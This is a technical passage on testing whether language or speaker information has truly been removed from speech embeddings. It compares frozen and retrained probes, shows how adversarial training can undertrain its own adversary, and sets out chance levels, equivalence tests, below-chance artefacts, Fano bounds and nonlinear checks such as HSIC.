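| Qwen3 | 24.3% | 29.6% | 18.6% | 100% | 99.71% |
| R1-Distill | 94.6% | 92.5% | 99.2% | 100% | 99.85% |
| GLM-Z1 | 33.7% | 49.4% | 29.1% | 100% | 99.93% |

New probes could still identify the language almost perfectly on Qwen3, even after 100 directions were deleted. A team that used only the frozen probe might have wrongly concluded that the edit removed most of the language information.

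Deleting the directions found without language labels reduced the frozen probe's accuracy about as much as deleting the language directions did. A drop in its accuracy is therefore not even evidence that an edit targeted language. A comparison with random directions would not have revealed this, because deleting those had no effect. One possible reason for the drop is that deleting high-variance directions also removes part of the overall average vector, which shifts every score by a constant, as in the worked example.

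Deleting more directions did not always reduce the frozen probe's accuracy further. In R1-Distill, its accuracy was 92.5% with ten directions deleted and 99.5% with 100 deleted.

Deleting the ten directions based on averages made the eleven averages equal for the competition problems, so linear guardedness held for them. It did not carry over to the other 250 problems, although they were in the same languages. Linear probes identified the language of those problems almost every time.

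Language is easy to identify in text because the words differ, so the gap between frozen and retrained probes may be smaller in speech. But the algebra above applies to any vectors.

### Running both tests

Researchers should not train the new probe on the recordings they used to fit the edit. Mean projection and LEACE make the languages' average embeddings exactly equal on those recordings, so a logistic regression trained on them learns to make the same guess for every recording. It scores at chance on new speakers, even if the languages' averages still differ in those speakers' edited embeddings. For example, Naowarat and colleagues' attempt to remove speaker identity seemed complete only when the probe was trained this way.

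Three groups of speakers avoid the problem:

1. Fit the removal method on the first group and apply it to the other two.
2. Train the original probe on the second group's unedited embeddings, and the new probe on the same group's edited embeddings.
3. Test on the third group. Apply the original probe to both the unedited and the edited embeddings, and the new probe to the edited ones.

If speakers are scarce, the groups can swap roles and researchers can average the results. The last two scores have the following interpretations:

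| Frozen probe | Retrained probe | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | Above chance | Language remains, but the old weights miss it |
| Above chance | Above chance | Language remains, and the old weights still detect some of it |
| Chance | Chance | Neither probe finds language, though another classifier might |
| Above chance | Chance | Something is probably wrong with the new probe's training |

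The last combination is suspicious because training could have given the new probe the same weights as the old one. The likely causes are too little data, too strong a penalty, or an overlap with the recordings used to fit the edit.

Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) used a similar design in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, where they tried to remove demographic information from models of tabular data and chest X-rays. They set aside data for training the probes, used five classifiers and reported the highest score. The score for detecting a patient's sex fell from 0.98 in both X-ray tasks to 0.62 in one and 0.64 in the other, on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. No method removed the information completely on any dataset.

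### Why the adversary's score is not a test

Adversarial training already includes a language classifier, the adversary, and researchers may use its score as the test instead of training a separate probe. Menta did this with LASE, a small network that turns WavLM's output into a speaker embedding of 256 numbers. The adversary classified each clip as one of four languages. Throughout the 1,000 training steps, its cross-entropy stayed near $\ln 4\approx1.386$, the value for giving each language a probability of one quarter. Menta took this as evidence of removal and reported no separate language probe.

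The adversary may simply have been undertrained. LASE's total loss is $\mathcal L_{\text{spk}}+\lambda_t\mathcal L_{\text{lang}}$, and the gradient reversal layer multiplies the signal to the speaker network by $-\lambda_t$ as well. With $\phi$ for the adversary's parameters and $\theta$ for the speaker network's, the training signals are

$$\mathbf g_\phi=\lambda_t\frac{\partial\mathcal L_{\text{lang}}}{\partial\phi},\qquad \mathbf g_\theta=\frac{\partial\mathcal L_{\text{spk}}}{\partial\theta}-\lambda_t^2\,\frac{\partial\mathcal L_{\text{lang}}}{\partial\theta}.$$

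For the first 200 steps $\lambda_t$ is zero, so the adversary learns nothing and the speaker network isn't trained to hide language. An untrained classifier usually gives every language about the same probability, which makes its loss close to $\ln 4$. The loss was therefore already near the value that was supposed to indicate success before adversarial training began.

After that, $\lambda_t$ never exceeds 0.1. This small weight may have slowed the adversary less than its size suggests, because Menta used AdamW, which largely cancels out a constant scaling of the training signal. But the adversary was trained for only 800 steps of 16 clips each, or about 11 passes through the training data, on embeddings that kept changing. The pressure on the speaker network to remove language information from its embeddings was also weak, at no more than a hundredth of its unweighted strength.

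Menta's results with ECAPA, another speaker model, are some evidence against this explanation. Under the same recipe, the adversary's loss swung between 0.4 and 2.5. A loss of 0.4 means the adversary typically gave the right language a probability of about 67%, so the recipe can produce an adversary that learns something. Menta infers that language is easier to hide in embeddings based on WavLM, but the adversary may have learned faster from ECAPA for some other reason, such as the scale of ECAPA's embeddings. Training new probes on both sets of finished embeddings would help settle the question.

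Menta's other evidence is that LASE reduced the drop in similarity when a voice changes language from 0.082 to 0.013, with a confidence interval that includes zero. Even a drop of 0.013 could leave language easy to detect. For embeddings of length 1, the expected drop is half the squared distance between a voice's average embeddings in two languages, so that distance would be about 0.16. Clips of the same voice in the same language had a similarity of 0.757, so random variation accounts for the remaining 0.243 of the squared length. If that variation is spread evenly over the embedding's 256 numbers, its standard deviation is about 0.03 in each direction, compared with the distance of 0.16 between languages.

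The two languages would then be about five standard deviations apart, as in the worked example. If every voice shifted in the same way, a linear probe could tell the languages apart more than 99% of the time. The similarity scores therefore can't rule out that LASE's embeddings encode language, though this calculation doesn't show that they do.

A direct test would take little work, since Menta released the model and the recordings. Each voice speaks all four languages, so a probe trained on seven voices and tested on the eighth couldn't use the voice to infer the language.

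### New classifiers find what the adversary missed

*Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (Elazar and Goldberg, 2018) is an early demonstration of the problem in text. Elazar and Goldberg trained networks to classify tweets while an adversary tried to predict the writer's race, gender or age. They balanced the data so that guessing would be right half the time. In one experiment, the adversary's accuracy was 49.0% after 50 passes through the data. They then froze the network and trained a new classifier with the same design as the adversary on the same data, and its accuracy reached 56.0%.

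The table gives the new classifiers' accuracy for networks trained with and without an adversary. The main task was to predict either the tweet's sentiment or whether it mentioned another user.

| Main task and hidden attribute | Without adversary | With adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mentions, race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mentions, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mentions, age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

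Adversarial training had removed some of the information about race, but very little about gender or age. On tweets not used in the adversarial training, the accuracy for race in the sentiment task was even higher, at 59.7%.

An adversary can stay at chance because the embeddings keep changing while it trains. Suppose the network keeps reversing the sign of the number that encodes language. The adversary's weights are then always out of date, although the language can be predicted perfectly from that number. Once training stops, the sign is no longer reversed and a new classifier can learn which sign corresponds to which language.

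Elazar and Goldberg tried larger adversaries, heavier weights on the adversarial loss, and several adversaries at once. Five adversaries lowered the new classifier's accuracy in the sentiment task from 56.0% to 54.8%, but with ten, the network could no longer learn its main task. No setting worked best in every case, and none removed the information completely.

*Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited* (Barrett, Kementchedjhieva, Elazar and colleagues, 2019) later repeated the gender and age experiments and tested the new classifiers on new authors. After adversarial training, accuracy was about 53.5% for both attributes, and mostly close to 50% on tweets, blogs and reviews from other collections. Accuracy on those other collections was also mostly close to 50% without an adversary. The age classifier, for example, fell from 67.9% on its own collection to about 50% or 51%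 on the others. Barrett and colleagues conclude that the classifiers had relied on patterns peculiar to one sample.

This is a good reason to test a retrained language probe on new speakers and, where possible, a second corpus. Barrett and colleagues applied the classifiers to the other collections unchanged, which is itself a frozen-probe test, so their failure there doesn't show that those collections' representations lacked information about gender and age. Classifiers trained within each collection might have succeeded.

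In speech, the adversary's score can even move in the opposite direction from an independent test. Srivastava, Bellet and colleagues (2019), in *Privacy-Preserving Adversarial Representation Learning in ASR*, tried to remove the speaker's identity from the internal representation of a speech recogniser. Even after they froze the recogniser's encoder and trained the adversary for five more passes, its accuracy at identifying 251 known speakers fell from 46.3% without adversarial training to 2.5% with it. But when they trained a separate speaker verification system on the representation and tested it on new people, its equal error rate fell from 23.07% to 19.56%, so by this measure adversarial training had made speakers easier to recognise.

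Results for one attribute don't carry over to another either. In *Causally Disentangled Contrastive Learning for Multilingual Speaker Embeddings*, Olijslager, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026) trained new linear and nonlinear probes on speaker embeddings after gradient reversal and found that it had made gender harder to detect but had little effect on age or accent. Language has to be tested with its own probe, like the one Shangguan and colleagues trained.

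Li and colleagues trained the adversary to convergence before switching on gradient reversal, which reduces the risk of undertraining. But the adversary can still fall behind once the speaker model begins to change.

### Overlapping clusters in a plot

Papers on removal often include two-dimensional plots of the embeddings, coloured by language, before and after the edit. The usual methods, t-SNE and UMAP, are designed to place recordings with similar embeddings close together. If the languages form separate clusters before the edit and overlap afterwards, the edit appears to have removed language.

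But these methods depend on distances across the whole embedding, while a linear probe can pick out a single direction. Suppose the number in the worked example is one of 1,024 in an embedding, and the other 1,023 also have a standard deviation of 1 but have the same average in both languages. Two recordings are then typically 45.3 apart if they are in the same language and 45.5 apart if they aren't. A plot based on such distances can show the two languages overlapping heavily even though a linear probe is right 99.4% of the time. The overlapping languages in de Seyssel and colleagues' plot are a real example.

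In *LANGSAE EDITING*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) use plots of this kind to support their method of removing language from text embeddings. Languages that had formed separate regions were more mixed after the edit. The researchers acknowledge that t-SNE distorts distances and that they fitted each plot separately, but they don't report a language probe on the edited embeddings.

Their own search results suggest that the embeddings still encoded language after the edit. They used questions in Chinese to search a collection with equal numbers of passages in ten languages. The edit reduced the share of Chinese passages among the irrelevant ones in the top 20 results from 97.7% to 40.4%. That is a large improvement, but the share should have been about 10% if the embeddings no longer encoded language.

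Scoring the clusters doesn't solve the problem. Srivastava and colleagues calculated silhouette scores, which are higher when each speaker's recordings form a tighter and more separate cluster. The score fell from −0.05 with a moderate adversarial weight to −0.09 with a strong one, which suggests that speakers became harder to tell apart. But the verification system's equal error rate also fell, from 21.97% to 19.56%, which means it distinguished speakers better under the strong weight.

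## Judging how close to chance the score is

A retrained probe rarely scores exactly at chance. With three languages it might score 36%, and researchers have to work out whether that differs from guessing and how much language information the embeddings could still contain. They also have to rule out two artefacts of the test, one that forces the score to chance and another that pushes it below chance.

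### The chance level

Predictors that ignore the embedding can get different scores. One always names the most common language, another picks a language at random with equal odds, and a third picks at random but names each language as often as it occurs. The third predictor's expected accuracy is the sum of each language's squared share of the data, which *Comparison of EEG-Features and Classification Methods for Motor Imagery*, a study of brain recordings, calls the proportional chance criterion. The table gives the expected scores on a large test set with three languages, either equally common or split 80/10/10.

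| Predictor | Accuracy, equal | Accuracy, 80/10/10 | Macro-F1, equal | Macro-F1, 80/10/10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the most common | 33% | 80% | 0.17 | 0.30 |
| Random, equal odds | 33% | 33% | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| Random, in proportion | 33% | 66% | 0.33 | 0.33 |

Balanced accuracy is 33% in all six cases. Plain accuracy should be compared with the highest baseline, because on the unbalanced data a probe with 75% accuracy would beat the proportional baseline and still do worse than always answering with the most common language.

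Macro-F1 is harder to interpret near chance. If a predictor ignores the embedding and predicts language $j$ with frequency $q_j$, and that language makes up a share $p_j$ of the data, its F1 for that language is $2p_jq_j/(p_j+q_j)$. Macro-F1, the average over $K$ languages, is then at most $1/K$, reached when $q_j=p_j$ for every language. With three equally common languages, a macro-F1 clearly above 0.33 is therefore evidence that language remains, but a score between 0.17 and 0.33 is ambiguous. If a stronger edit lowers macro-F1 from 0.33 to 0.17, the probe may only have switched from guessing among all three languages to always predicting one.

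### Sampling error

A score from a limited number of speakers is only an estimate. If a probe makes one decision for each of $n$ test speakers and gets a share $\hat a$ right, an approximate 95% interval for its true accuracy is

$$\hat a\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat a(1-\hat a)}{n}}.$$

With 150 speakers, a score of 33% has a 95% margin of error of 7.5 points, giving a range of about 26% to 41%. Halving the width of that range takes four times as many speakers. With very few speakers, a classifier can score well by chance. *Promises, Pitfalls, and Basic Guidelines for Applying Machine Learning Classifiers*, a guide for psychiatric imaging, cites work by Combrisson and Jerbi in which classifiers reached 70% accuracy on small two-class datasets with meaningless labels.

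Here $n$ must count speakers and not clips. If each of the 150 speakers contributes 20 clips, putting 3,000 into the formula gives an interval of only 1.7 points either way. That is too narrow, because a probe that gets one of a person's clips wrong will probably get others wrong too. If the outcomes for two clips of the same speaker have a correlation of $\rho$, then $m$ clips from each of $n$ speakers are worth about

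$$\frac{nm}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With $\rho=0.5$, the 3,000 clips are worth 286, and the interval is 5.5 points either way. With $\rho=1$, they are worth 150.

Resampling avoids the need to estimate $\rho$. Researchers draw 150 speakers from the test set with replacement, keep all of each speaker's clips, recompute the score, and repeat this 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the scores form the interval. He, Li and colleagues (2026) resampled patients and photographed people this way in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, a study of image embeddings. They note that these intervals leave out the variation that would come from retraining the probes.

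The spread of scores across cross-validation folds is not a good measure of how close the score is to chance. *Cross-validation failure* (2017), a paper on brain imaging, warns that the standard error across folds strongly underestimates the true error. One reason is that the folds share most of their training data, so their scores are not independent.

Choosing the edit with the lowest score biases that score downward, and a confidence interval for a single score doesn't account for this. Suppose a team tries ten strengths of a removal method, and the probe's true accuracy is 40% after each. With 150 test speakers and independent errors, the lowest of the ten scores would average about 34%. Testing all ten on the same speakers makes the errors similar and the bias smaller, but it is safer to choose the strength on one set of speakers and report the score on another.

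### Permutation tests

A permutation test turns the shuffled-label control into a p-value. Researchers run the control $B$ times, shuffling the labels by speaker. If $b$ of the shuffled scores are at least as high as the score with the real labels, the p-value is $(1+b)/(B+1)$. With 999 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 0.001.

Shuffling clip by clip can give badly misleading results. In *Multivariate classification of neuroimaging data with nested subclasses*, Jamalabadi, Alizadeh and colleagues (2018) trained a classifier to distinguish brain recordings of ten people looking at faces from those of ten others looking at houses. It reached 82.4% accuracy. The researchers then regrouped whole people into two meaningless classes, each drawn half from one condition and half from the other. The classifier still averaged 78.5%, and the real score only just beat this baseline (p < 0.045).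 Shuffling single recordings would have suggested a baseline of 50%, making the effect of faces and houses look much larger.

The baseline rises above chance when the same speakers appear in both the training and test data, so putting each speaker in only one of the two sets should bring it back to chance.

Permutation also avoids assuming that scores follow a bell-shaped distribution. *Classification based hypothesis testing in neuroscience* (2016), an earlier paper from the same group, found that cross-validated accuracies from small samples with weak effects have a lopsided distribution, with the most common scores above chance and a long tail reaching far below it. It therefore recommends p-values from randomisation over standard parametric tests.

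### Showing that the excess is small

A p-value above 0.05 does not show that a probe is at chance. If the probe correctly identifies the language of 57 of 150 speakers, its score is 38% and the one-sided p-value is about 0.13. The 95% interval runs from 30% to 46%, so the result is compatible with no language information and with a good deal of it. A small test set makes it easy to get a nonsignificant result even when language information remains. With 150 speakers, a one-sided test at the 5% level fails to detect a true accuracy of 40% about half the time, and with 50 speakers it fails about three times out of four.

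An equivalence test starts from the opposite assumption. Before seeing the results, researchers choose a margin $\delta$, the largest excess over chance that they would regard as harmless. The hypothesis to reject is that the probe's true accuracy exceeds chance by $\delta$ or more. At the 5% level, they can reject it if

$$\hat a+1.645\sqrt{\frac{\hat a(1-\hat a)}{n}}<\frac1K+\delta.$$

This is the upper half of a full equivalence test, which also rules out a score far below chance. The full test usually consists of two one-sided tests, and it succeeds if the whole 90% interval lies within the margin on either side of chance.

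Such tests need more speakers than most clinical speech corpora have. With 150 speakers and a score of exactly one third, the upper confidence limit is 39.7%. The team could claim that accuracy is less than 10 points above chance, but not that it is less than 5 points above. To have an 80% probability of establishing the 5-point margin when true accuracy is at chance, the team would need about 550 test speakers, even with a one-sided test.

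The margin should depend on how much language information would harm the downstream system. He et al. instead set their margin in advance from noise, by shuffling the attacker's training labels and using the 97.5th percentile of the resulting scores, with a floor of 0.02. They scored probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random example with the attribute above a random example without it, which is 0.5 for guessing. The margin was 0.023 for a large collection of face photographs and 0.079 for a smaller one of chest X-rays. They used it to compare removal methods and to detect leakage, and they state that it is not a tolerance for additional leakage. It would be a perverse standard for successful removal, because a smaller and noisier study would get a more generous margin.

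### Scores that have to be at chance

Some scores are guaranteed to be at chance, such as that of a logistic regression trained on the same recordings researchers used to equalise the averages. This follows from a theorem in *LEACE* (2023), the paper that introduced the LEACE method.

He and colleagues measured how much probe scores on the data used to fit LEACE can differ from scores on new data. They applied LEACE to embeddings of face photographs from four image models, for 85 pairs of attributes. A linear probe trained and scored on the fitting data had an AUROC of exactly 0.5 every time. Linear probes trained and tested on photographs of other people had an average AUROC between 0.538 and 0.554, depending on the model.

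A small excess like this is what sampling error in the fitted averages would produce. For an embedding of $d$ numbers, two classes and $n$ fitting examples, a share $p$ of them in one class, He and colleagues give a rough upper reference for the AUROC on new data:

$$\Phi\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{d-1}{2n\,p(1-p)}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With 1,024 numbers and two equally common languages, this is 0.90 for 1,200 independent fitting examples and 0.66 for 12,000. Real probes, trained on limited data, do worse. The formula assumes that the original difference between the classes was large compared with the error in measuring it.

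A table of the probe's predictions helps to identify a score that is at chance by construction. If the probe predicts the same language for every test speaker and its score is identical in every repetition, it has probably learned to give a constant answer. The next check is whether its training recordings were also used to fit the edit.

### Scores below chance

A score well below chance can look like especially thorough removal, but it usually means that the test is faulty. Suppose researchers centre each language using all its speakers, then test by leaving out one speaker at a time. The classifier assigns the left-out speaker to the language with the nearest average. Let $\mathbf x_i$ be that speaker's edited embedding, measured from the common average, and let $j$ be the speaker's language, with $n_j$ speakers. Write $\mathbf m_j$ for the average of the remaining speakers of $j$ and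 $\mathbf m_l$ for the average of any other language. Then

$$\begin{aligned}
\sum_{k\in j}\mathbf x_k&=\mathbf 0,\\
\mathbf m_j&=\frac{1}{n_j-1}\sum_{k\in j,\;k\neq i}\mathbf x_k=-\frac{\mathbf x_i}{n_j-1},\\
\lVert\mathbf x_i-\mathbf m_j\rVert&=\frac{n_j}{n_j-1}\lVert\mathbf x_i\rVert\;>\;\lVert\mathbf x_i\rVert=\lVert\mathbf x_i-\mathbf m_l\rVert .
\end{aligned}$$

The average for the speaker's own language is always the furthest away. With 50 speakers per language, it is only 2% further than the others, but that is enough to make the classifier wrong about everyone whose edited embedding isn't exactly at the common average. Mean projection and LEACE also have this effect if researchers fit them to all the speakers, because they make the averages exactly equal.

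If a classifier choosing between two languages scores 0%, reversing every answer would give 100% accuracy. That wouldn't show that the embeddings of new speakers encode language, because the researchers introduced the language information when they used each test speaker's embedding and language label to compute the correction.

Removing confounds from brain-imaging data can cause the same problem. Snoek, Miletić and Scholte (2018), in *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data*, tried to predict gender from brain scans after removing the effect of brain size. When they fitted the correction to the whole dataset, some scores fell significantly below chance. They then simulated random data, varying how strongly the confound correlated with the class. Accuracy fell as the correlation rose, reaching 0% when the confound and the class were identical and the data had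 1,000 features. A language probe is this extreme case, because language is both the factor the edit removes and the class the probe predicts.

A classifier can score below chance because the correction leaves each feature less correlated with the class than it would be in random data. If the correlation over the whole dataset is exactly zero, a positive correlation in the training part requires a negative one in the test part, so the classifier learns relationships that are reversed there.

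The standard remedy is to fit the correction within each fold, using only the training data, and apply it unchanged to the test data. When Snoek and colleagues did this, their simulated scores returned to chance. Chyzhyk, Varoquaux and colleagues (2022) give the same advice in *How to remove or control confounds in predictive models*, because fitting the correction to all the data at once makes the training and test data depend on each other. In *Confound Removal and Normalization in Practice*, which predicts sex from brain scans, corrections fitted within folds also gave estimates closer to performance on new data.

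For a language probe, this remedy replaces one artefact with the other, because the score is at chance by construction when the edit and the probe use the same training fold. Using three separate groups of speakers, as described earlier, avoids both artefacts.

Leaving out one speaker at a time can cause below-chance scores even when the embeddings haven't been edited. With 50 speakers in each of three languages, leaving out a German speaker leaves 49 German speakers in the training data and 50 speakers of each other language. A probe that can't extract useful information from the embeddings predicts the most common language, so it never predicts German for a German speaker. *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation* (Austin, Pe'er and Korem, 2024) reports an average AUROC of 0.23 for logistic regression on random two-class data under this scheme. Choosing $\lambda$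 this way also favours too weak a penalty.

Austin and colleagues correct the imbalance by also dropping a random training example from the opposite class. With three languages, that means dropping one speaker from each of the other two. Folds with exactly the same mix of classes also work, but approximately balanced folds do not. When Austin and colleagues left out five examples at a time and the classes didn't divide evenly, the AUROCs were still below 0.45.

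Balancing the order of recordings can also push a probe's score below chance. *The Same Analysis Approach* (Görgen, Hebart and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment in which each of two conditions comes first equally often, so that order cancels out on average. In a speech version, four bilinguals record German and Spanish, two starting with each language. Suppose one number in the embedding is 10 in everyone's first recording and 20 in the second, whatever the language. Both languages then average 15. If the test speaker started with German, the other three average 16.7 in German and 13.3 in Spanish. The test speaker's German recording has a value of 10, which is closer to the Spanish average, and their Spanish recording has a value of 20, which is closer to the German average. The probe gets both wrong, and the same happens when any other speaker is tested.

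Small samples can also produce low scores by bad luck. In a blog post, Etzel (2016) split 24 simulated values from two slightly different classes into three folds, and in one fold a classifier got only one of eight right. Etzel advises treating scores well below chance as a sign that something is wrong, and checking for mislabelled data and unbalanced folds. Kowalczyk and Chapelle show in *An Analysis of the Anti-Learning Phenomenon for the Class Symmetric Polyhedron* that some datasets systematically produce worse-than-random test scores for reasons other than overfitting.

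These biases matter even when the score isn't below chance, because a downward bias can offset a real leak and leave the probe at 33%, as if the removal had been perfect. Görgen and colleagues recommend running the same analysis on simulated data with no effect in it. For a removal test, researchers would replace the embeddings with random numbers and repeat everything, including the edit. If the average score isn't at chance, the procedure is biased. Shuffling the labels only after the edit would miss the centring problem, because the edit equalised the averages of the true languages, not those of the shuffled groups.

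### From accuracy to information

Fano's inequality converts a probe's accuracy into a minimum amount of information about language in the embedding. Suppose someone knows the probe's answer and wants to know the true language. They first need to learn whether the probe was wrong, which takes at most $H_b(e)$ bits on average for an error rate of $e$, where

$$H_b(e)=-e\log_2e-(1-e)\log_2(1-e).$$

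If it was wrong, they need at most $\log_2(K-1)$ more bits to pick out the right one of the other languages. For $K$ equally common languages, the total uncertainty was $\log_2K$ bits to begin with, so the embedding must supply at least

$$I\ge\log_2K-H_b(e)-e\log_2(K-1).$$

For three languages, the maximum is 1.58 bits.

| Probe accuracy | Minimum information |
|---|---|
| 99% | 1.49 bits |
| 94% | 1.20 bits |
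| 62% | 0.25 bits |
| 40% | 0.01 bits |
| 33% | 0 bits |

The formula uses the true accuracy, which a test set only estimates. If the 62% came from 150 test speakers, the lower end of its confidence interval is about 54%, and an accuracy of 54% guarantees only 0.13 bits.

The true amount of information can be much larger than the minimum. For example, an embedding might reveal the language of 24% of recordings with certainty and rule out one of the three languages for the rest. The best possible classifier would be right 62% of the time, but the embedding would provide 0.82 bits. Researchers can't find how much information an edit removed by subtracting the minimum after the edit from the minimum before it. If accuracy falls from 99% to 62%, the minimum falls by 1.24 bits, but the information may have fallen by far less.

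With three equally common languages, a probe accuracy of 33% implies a minimum of zero bits of information about language, so it can't rule out an embedding that encodes language perfectly in a form the probe can't use. When the languages are unbalanced, even the best possible classifier can score at chance on an embedding that carries some information about language. Suppose English makes up 80% of recordings overall, but 90% of those with one kind of embedding and 70% of those with another, equally common kind. "English" is always the best answer, so accuracy stays at 80%, although the embedding provides about 0.05 bits if the other two languages are equally common within each kind.

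Cross-entropy can reveal information of this kind. Subtracting a probe's expected cross-entropy on new speakers from that of the best constant guess gives another lower bound on the information the embeddings contain about language. With three equally common languages, a probe with 62% accuracy and an expected cross-entropy of 1.2 bits implies at least 0.38 bits, compared with 0.25 from Fano's inequality. The *LEACE* paper uses a related measure, the information that a given family of classifiers can extract, and notes that this is also only a lower bound on the total information.

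## Looking for language that a linear probe misses

If an edit gives every language the same average embedding, logistic regression can't use those averages to tell languages apart. But embeddings might still vary more in one language than in another, or two embedding dimensions might be correlated in only one language. Linear probes miss these differences, so researchers also need nonlinear tests and a rule for when to stop adding them.

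### Equal averages, different spreads

Suppose that after an edit, one number in the embedding is normally distributed with a mean of 0 in both German and Spanish, but its standard deviation is 1 in German and 3 in Spanish. If the two languages are equally common, logistic regression on this number gives each language a probability of one half for every recording.

A rule that ignores the sign of the number does better. Values near zero are more likely to be German and values far from zero are more likely to be Spanish. The two are equally likely where

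$$e^{-h^2/2}=\tfrac13\,e^{-h^2/18},\qquad\text{so}\qquad |h|=\tfrac32\sqrt{\ln 3}\approx1.57 .$$

A rule that answers "German" when the number's absolute value is below 1.57 and "Spanish" otherwise is right for 88% of German recordings and 60% of Spanish ones, or 74% overall. With ten independent numbers like this, a threshold on the sum of their squares classifies 99% of recordings correctly, while logistic regression still does no better than chance.

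As in the earlier one-number example, a linear boundary set by hand can still beat chance. Answering "Spanish" only for values above +1.57 is right 62% of the time. He et al. point out that equal averages don't force the AUROC to 0.5 either, because AUROC measures ranking.

Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022), in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, use a measure of information that depends on the probe. For a family $\mathcal V$ of probes, it is

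$$I_{\mathcal V}(\mathbf h\to z)=H_{\mathcal V}(z)-H_{\mathcal V}(z\mid\mathbf h),$$

where $z$ is the language, $H_{\mathcal V}(z)$ is the lowest cross-entropy the family can reach without the embedding, and $H_{\mathcal V}(z\mid\mathbf h)$ is the lowest it can reach with it. In the worked example, linear probes extract 0 bits. Logistic regression that also receives $h^2$ extracts about 0.27 bits, which is all the information there is.

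A language shift doesn't change such differences in spread and, as explained earlier, can even make language easier to detect. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* reports the same effect for toxicity in a text model. New probes distinguished toxic from non-toxic prompts with 86.8% accuracy before any edit and 99.2% after mean matching, the equivalent of a language shift.

### Speakers that a linear probe could no longer identify

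The clearest evidence from speech concerns speakers rather than languages. In *Analyzing Speaker Information in Self-Supervised Models to Improve Zero-Resource Speech Processing*, Van Niekerk, Nortje and colleagues (2021) used a contrastive predictive coding model trained on English. They standardised its output within each recording by subtracting the average frame and scaling each dimension to a variance of 1. They then trained probes on single frames from 40 speakers and tested them on other recordings of the same people. The nonlinear probe was a network with one hidden layer of 1,024 units.

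| Probe | Frames | Speech sound | Speaker | Gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Original | 75.7% | 93.4% | 96.7% |
| Linear | Standardised | 77.0% | 14.8% | 55.3% |
| Network | Original | 80.1% | 99.5% | 99.8% |
| Network | Standardised | 79.7% | 89.0% | 98.1% |

Guessing gives an accuracy of 2.5% for speaker and 50% for gender. The linear probe's results suggested that standardising had removed nearly all information about gender, yet the network still identified gender almost every time. The abstract describes standardising as effectively removing speaker information, but the paper's discussion limits that claim to the linear case.

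Standardising equalised the variances as well as the averages, so the surviving information must lie elsewhere, for example in how the numbers vary together. The experiment doesn't carry over directly to pooled embeddings, because standardising each recording separately and then averaging its frames turns every embedding into zeros.

Van Niekerk and colleagues also replaced each frame with the nearest of 50 cluster centres. Linear probes then scored 3.1% for speaker and 50.9% for gender on the standardised frames. This is stronger evidence of removal than a low linear score on continuous features, because a linear probe can generally learn any rule that assigns a label to each of 50 points in 512 dimensions. But the sequence of clusters over a whole recording might still identify the speaker. The replacement also reduced accuracy on speech sounds to 48.5%.

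The network's lead over the linear probe in identifying speakers was only 6 points before standardising and 74 points afterwards. A small gap on unedited embeddings is therefore no reason to skip nonlinear probes after an edit. *Heard but Not Heeded* (2026), a study of audio-language models, found almost no gap when it probed for information about how something was said. At 19 layers of four unedited models, small networks scored between 4.1 points below linear probes and 0.4 points above them. The paper concludes that the linear scores are close to the best that any probe could achieve. But a network can represent any linear rule, so one that scores 4 points lower has probably trained badly, and its score is weak evidence of the best possible score.

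### Speakers that a classifier could not name

Nonlinear classifiers can miss information too. Srivastava and colleagues trained a three-layer recurrent network as an adversary to identify speakers from a speech recogniser. It almost completely failed after adversarial training, while a separate verification system became more accurate. The table gives their full results, with the recogniser's word error rate in the last column.

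| Representation | Accuracy at naming 251 speakers | Equal error rate on new speakers | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acoustic input features | 93.1% | 5.72% | – |
| Recogniser, no adversary | 46.3% | 23.07% | 10.9% |
| Moderate adversarial weight | 6.4% | 21.97% | 12.5% |
| Strong adversarial weight | 2.5% | 19.56% | 12.5% |

The adversary had to choose from a fixed list of speakers, whereas the verification system could work with people it had never heard. Srivastava and colleagues suggest that the adversary was never trained for verification, and that its size, the number of speakers or the adversarial weight may also have mattered. The verification system also had about 374,000 training recordings, many of them altered copies, while the adversary had 27,500. The experiment can't show which difference was decisive, but it shows that a classifier's failure is poor evidence that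 another kind of test will fail.

A similar doubt applies to a method for hiding a speaker's sex. In *Adversarial Disentanglement of Speaker Representation for Attribute-Driven Privacy Preservation*, Noé, Mohammadamini and colleagues (2020) trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses and then reconstructs its input, against a sex classifier. The AUROC of a separate classifier, trained beforehand on original embeddings, fell from 0.99 to 0.55 on test data, while the equal error rate for recognising speakers rose only from 1.72% to 2.36%. Noé and colleagues concede that a newly trained classifier might still detect the speaker's sex, and their own estimates give some reason to expect it. Each number in the edited embedding still shared 0.019 bits with the speaker's sex on average, down from 0.19. These small amounts could add up across hundreds of numbers, although some of the estimate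 may reflect chance differences among the test speakers.

### Measuring dependence without a classifier

The Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) detects nonlinear differences without training a classifier. It relies on a kernel, a function that measures how similar two embeddings are. The Gaussian kernel,

$$k(\mathbf h,\mathbf h')=\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert\mathbf h-\mathbf h'\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

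is 1 for identical embeddings and approaches 0 as they move apart. It equals the dot product of two much longer vectors, $\varphi(\mathbf h)$ and $\varphi(\mathbf h')$, which nobody has to compute. For language labels,

$$\text{HSIC}=\sum_j p_j^2\,\lVert\mathbf m_j-\mathbf m\rVert^2,$$

where $p_j$ is the share of recordings in language $j$, $\mathbf m_j$ is the average of $\varphi(\mathbf h)$ in that language and $\mathbf m$ is the overall average. Linear guardedness requires equal averages of $\mathbf h$, whereas an HSIC of zero requires equal averages of $\varphi(\mathbf h)$. With a Gaussian kernel, that happens only if the embeddings have the same distribution in every language.

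In the worked example, with $\sigma=1$, the average similarity is 0.58 between two German recordings, 0.23 between two Spanish ones, and 0.30 between a German and a Spanish one. If the distributions matched, all three would be equal.

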